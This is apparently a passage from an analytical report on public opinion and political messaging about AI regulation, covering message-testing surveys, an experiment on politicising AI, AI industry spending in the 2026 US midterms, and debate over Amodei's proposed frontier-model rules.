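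Diffusion also recommends presenting regulation as a way to rein in billionaires. In its survey, 63.5% preferred to "rein in the unchecked power of billionaires" and 27.1% preferred to support business and engineers. Most Green voters (90%) and most voters for Reform UK, a right-wing populist party (55%), chose the first option, though the two groups agree on little else. But neither option, as Diffusion describes them, mentions AI, so the result shows that people dislike powerful billionaires without showing that the phrase would win support for an AI law.

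Stone also warns campaigners against talking only about children, since a government could respond with age checks without addressing copyright, workers' rights or corporate power. Trippenbach and colleagues see a similar danger but still recommend starting with harms such as those to children. They disagree about what politicians will do after a campaign succeeds, which message tests can't settle.

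Gilbert and Zandermann's advice to talk about practical uses may not conflict with Diffusion's results. Diffusion says its growth message shows that talk of benefits persuades poorly, but that message promised leadership in trusted AI and risk-based rules, not a practical benefit such as a faster doctor's appointment. The two studies were also aimed at different public responses. A speech could make people more willing to try an AI service without increasing their support for a regulator, or the reverse.

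### What happens to the tested words

Research has changed the wording of some messages. Engagious replaced warnings from executives with the Hugging Face story after poor results in dial tests, and it recommended calling for specific rules rather than "more regulation". President Trump responded to a crude form of opinion research when he dropped "supreme intelligence" after his followers objected.

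It is harder to show that a politician uses a phrase because somebody tested it. Bores's group and Diffusion both contrast the public with billionaires, but politicians had been attacking billionaires long before anyone asked a focus group about AI. Private research would often be the best evidence, but campaigns rarely publish it.

Wording also changes answers. Diffusion randomly assigned respondents to different versions of a question about regulation. A version about dependence on the United States produced a 10-point national lift, and one about competition with China produced a lift of 2 points. Random assignment makes this stronger evidence than the comparison of messages, but it still measures answers given within the same survey. (American conservatives in Engagious's groups were more worried about China, so the lesson may not travel.)

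### An experiment on politicising AI

The largest experiment on political messages about AI found effects that didn't last. Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026), in *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy in October and November 2024 to find out why AI hadn't divided the parties, even though most people expected it to destroy jobs.

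Even among people who read no message, 66% thought AI would reduce jobs, 64% wanted politicians to intervene on AI and automation, and 45% said they would sign a petition. The other participants read one of three statements by an invented politician. The optimistic statement promised new jobs and support for AI, the pessimistic one predicted job losses and promised to protect workers, and the balanced one combined the two.

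| Statement | Demand for political intervention | Willingness to sign any petition |
|---|---|---|
| Optimistic | −2.6 points | −3.0 points |
| Balanced | +4.0 points | −3.5 points |
| Pessimistic | +6.7 points | No significant change |

The balanced statement made people more supportive of government action but less willing to sign anything, which is a good reason to treat opinion and mobilisation separately. Battiston and colleagues conclude that politicising AI reduces mobilisation. Their results support a narrower conclusion, because the pessimistic statement, the one most like a campaign against AI, neither significantly increased nor significantly reduced signing.

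The statements also brought people's views closer together. The optimistic statement mostly affected pessimists, and the pessimistic one mostly made optimists worry about jobs. On an issue like immigration, a party can win by rousing its own supporters. If similar messages about AI move people towards the middle, party strategists have less reason to use them. Battiston and colleagues add that parties can't yet tell who will gain and who will lose from the technology, so they don't know which voters to appeal to.

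Two features of the study may have made AI look less divisive than it would be in a real campaign. The politician was invented, so voters had no party loyalty to follow, whereas a statement by Trump or Sanders would have split the audience. The statements were also about jobs and the economy, so the results may not apply to warnings about extinction.

Almost 43% of the full sample said they would sign one of the petitions, but only about 3% did so on Change.org. The researchers couldn't match those signatures to the statements people had read, so the table shows only effects on intentions. When they surveyed 2,991 of the participants again about two months later, the differences in demand for intervention had disappeared.

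### Money and votes in the 2026 midterms

By 2026 American politicians no longer avoided the subject, and AI companies and their investors were spending heavily on elections. Much of the money went through super PACs, which can raise and spend unlimited sums as long as they don't coordinate with candidates. Leading the Future, which OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz helped fund, spent more than $7.6 million against Bores when he ran for Congress. Gioino attributes this spending to Bores's safety law. Public First Action, which had $20 million from Anthropic, spent money to support him. Outside groups spent over $40 million on the race, and Bores lost. Because AI money was spent on both sides, his defeat is poor evidence that voters disliked his law.

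The industry then met resistance from voters in both parties. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reported a few days before the election that AI super PACs were changing tactics because of the backlash. Public opinion seems to have changed a campaign's behaviour here, rather than the reverse. Democrats saw an opportunity and bought $4 million of advertising in four close House races, according to *In the first "AI election," Democrats launch an ad blitz* (Curi, 2026). The ads tested whether anxiety about AI could hurt Republican incumbents.

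Super PACs from the AI and cryptocurrency industries spent $250 million between them but did poorly in close contests. White (2026) found in *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways* that their side had lost nine of the 12 competitive races decided by the morning after the vote. They had spent $74.7 million on the losing side of those races and $28.3 million on the winning side. The groups could still boast of victories because they had also backed candidates in safe seats, as White (2026) explains in a later tally, *How crypto and AI lost the midterms, and why they say they didn’t*.

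Public First called the result "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts", as Stan (2026) reports in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, but that goes too far. Most of the Republicans whom AI super PACs backed did lose, but Democrats won control of Congress that night, and many of those Republicans would presumably have lost anyway. White's totals also include cryptocurrency money. Showing that voters punished candidates for their AI donors would require comparing those candidates with similar ones who had no AI donors.

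Polls around the election suggest that AI decided few votes. In mid-September, *Voters give edge to GOP over Dems on AI* (Rothschild, 2026) reported a New York Times/Siena poll in which slightly more voters trusted Republicans than Democrats to handle AI. Republicans lost the election despite this edge. In late October, an article by Mousicos ran under a headline saying that superintelligent AI could affect how Americans voted the following week. After the election, the Republican pollster Brent Buchanan said AI had been "literally the bottom option at one percent of what drove their vote" (Mills, 2026, *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*).

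Voters were much more decisive when AI was on the ballot by itself. The side opposing development won 40 of 41 local votes on data centres. Chow (2026), in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, also credits anger about data centres with helping to shape important races. The local results are compatible with Buchanan's 1%, because voters choosing a senator have to weigh AI against inflation and health care, which they don't have to do in a local vote on data centres. When Buchanan asked which industries Democrats should crack down on, his respondents also put AI companies alongside health insurers and drug makers.

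Fear of superintelligence may have had little to do with any of this. Andrew Mamo, who advised Democratic campaigns in several states, told *Newsweek* that voters weren't angry about one thing. He said they felt that the world was "spinning faster and less and less in their control". People campaigning about extinction and people campaigning about electricity bills could both claim those voters, and the election results don't show which group would be right.

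### Amodei's plan and Sacks's reply

The argument after the election shows how people can frame the same rules in two competing ways. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Anthropic's Dario Amodei proposed laws requiring the companies that build the most advanced AI to assess risks, submit to outside testing and admit evaluators to their laboratories. Under his proposal, the government could block risky training, and a company would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause.

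David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", as Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (December 2026). The phrase usually means that an industry has shaped regulation to its own advantage, for example by supporting rules that smaller rivals can't afford to follow. Amodei's frame draws attention to what could go wrong without the rules, and Sacks's to who profits from them. Both concerns could be justified, since a 60-day wait might prevent an accident and also protect a company that is already ahead.

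Each man could cite a poll in his favor. Voters in the AI Policy Institute's survey supported mandatory testing before release by 71% to 13%. But Quinnipiac found that most adults distrust the leaders of AI companies, which makes a plan written by one of those leaders easy to attack. Neither poll shows whether these rules would entrench Anthropic. That depends on how much the rules cost and who would have to follow them.

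Nobody seems to have published a test of the two frames against each other. It would need at least four groups of voters. One would read only the list of rules, another the rules with Amodei's name on them, a third the rules with Sacks's objection, and a fourth all three. If adding Amodei's name were enough to lower support, voters would be reacting to him, whereas a drop only in the groups that read the objection would mean that Sacks's argument had persuaded them.

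### Whether opinion has changed the law

The 40 local votes are the clearest case of opinion becoming policy, because voters made the decision themselves. The evidence that public opinion moves legislatures is much weaker. Labour promised binding rules for the most advanced AI in its 2024 manifesto, but Diffusion notes that no AI bill had followed, despite the 85% who want stronger laws. On copyright, the UK government preferred to let AI companies train on creative work unless its owners objected, while 70% of the public wanted restrictions.

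Gioino compares AI with gun control in the United States. Most Americans have wanted stricter gun laws for years, and close to 90% in both parties support background checks, yet Congress rarely acts. People often blame lobbying. AI may follow the same pattern, since a large majority with a mild preference often loses to a small group that cares about little else.

New York passed Bores's law, the RAISE Act, in late 2025. Polls had shown support for regulation by then, but Gioino credits a coalition of 55 organisations with getting the law passed. Public support may have made it easier to recruit those organisations, made it harder for the governor to refuse, or made no difference.

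Legislators publicly cite polls on AI. Bores quotes his 80%, and supporters of the Sanders and Casar bill can quote their 68%. But these politicians had already chosen their positions, and a number that helps someone defend a bill didn't necessarily persuade them to write it. A legislator who changed sides after seeing a poll would be better evidence that polls influence legislators, but no published account seems to describe one.

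Bores's experience suggests that events may move politicians faster. He told Gioino that 16 members of Congress had contacted him in the week since Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, before his group's poll had appeared. The members may have been reacting to the news itself or to what they expected voters to think of it. In the second case, public opinion would have influenced them even though no poll had measured it.

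An experiment could separate these explanations. Before a state legislature voted on an AI bill, researchers could poll every district and send the results to a randomly chosen half of the members. If those members voted more in line with their districts than the others did, the poll would have changed policy. If both halves matched their districts equally closely, the members either already knew what their voters wanted or had other reasons for their votes.
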